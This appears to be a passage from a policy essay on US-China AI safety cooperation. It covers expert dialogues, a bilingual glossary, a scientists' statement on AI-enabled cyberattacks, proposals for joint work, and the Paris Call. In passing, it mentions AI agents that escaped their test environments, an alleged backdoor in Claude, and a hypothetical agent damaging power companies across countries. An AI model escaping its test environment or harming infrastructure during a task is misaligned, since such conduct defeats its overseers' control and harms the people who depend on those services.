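The series run by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has done this since 2019. It has focused on AI and national security, and participants have worked on a glossary of AI terms in Chinese and English. A shared glossary is useful because officials who use the same word for different things can believe they agree when they don't. The Chinese word 安全, for instance, covers both "safety" and "security", so an American might take a proposal on 安全 to be about preventing accidents when its author also had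 political stability in mind.

Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion on 23 November about the official dialogue and the incident channel. The subject had thus moved from expert meetings to talks between governments, though the order of events alone doesn't prove that the experts caused this change. Governments had many other reasons to act in 2026, including incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments.

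Scientists hold a parallel series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the fifth, held in London in April 2026. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, and other participants signed a statement calling on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could, within a year, acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use. The signatories can't order a company to withhold a model, but agreement among Chinese and Western scientists on so specific a forecast makes it harder for either government to dismiss the danger as the other's propaganda.

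These exchanges depend on people being able to meet. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to do so, and that some must worry that joining a discussion will make later travel or academic work harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. Xiao's center runs one of the best-known series of these talks, so it has an interest in them, but anyone who needs a visa or an employer's permission does face this difficulty.

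### Safety cooperation during competition

Optimists can point to many Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects them from 2017 onwards. They include Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The memo sets out to find encouraging signs, so it is useful as a record of what Chinese leaders have said in public but much less useful for predicting what they would give up. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) argues that international coordination is quite possible because Chinese officials and scientists understand the risks. Cooperation requires that understanding, but a government can understand the risks and still fear falling behind more.

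Xiao's essay gives reasons for that fear on both sides. American officials talked of sanctions after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close enough to the best American ones to shock Silicon Valley. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. In China, the national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Each government can defend such steps as security measures, which makes it hard to keep safety talks separate from the rivalry.

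Xiao suggests that the two countries start by working together against terrorists and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They could also agree on which types of critical infrastructure deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activity. A joint technical group could compare ways of testing models and reporting accidents. Talks about children and jobs would be even less sensitive and might build goodwill.

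This order is plausible, but it postpones the hardest cases. The most capable attackers include the two governments, and a test that shows how a model could help a criminal may also show how it could help an intelligence service. Xiao criticises Beijing as well as Washington, noting that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the talks and has let the United States shape most of the proposed topics. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from a Chinese state university.

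Other governments and companies have started without the two powers. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the Call covers some of the most advanced American models. Google and Meta did not sign, and the Call does not require Washington or Beijing to share what their own agencies learn.

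The Call and the China-US channel could each cover some of the other's gaps. If an AI agent built in California began to damage power companies in several countries, its developer could alert the Call's other signatories directly, while the US government warned the Chinese government. Both arrangements are voluntary, and whoever sends the first warning will have to admit a failure to a competitor. The United States and China agreed to a channel despite their rivalry, but that rivalry gives each of them a reason to delay using it.
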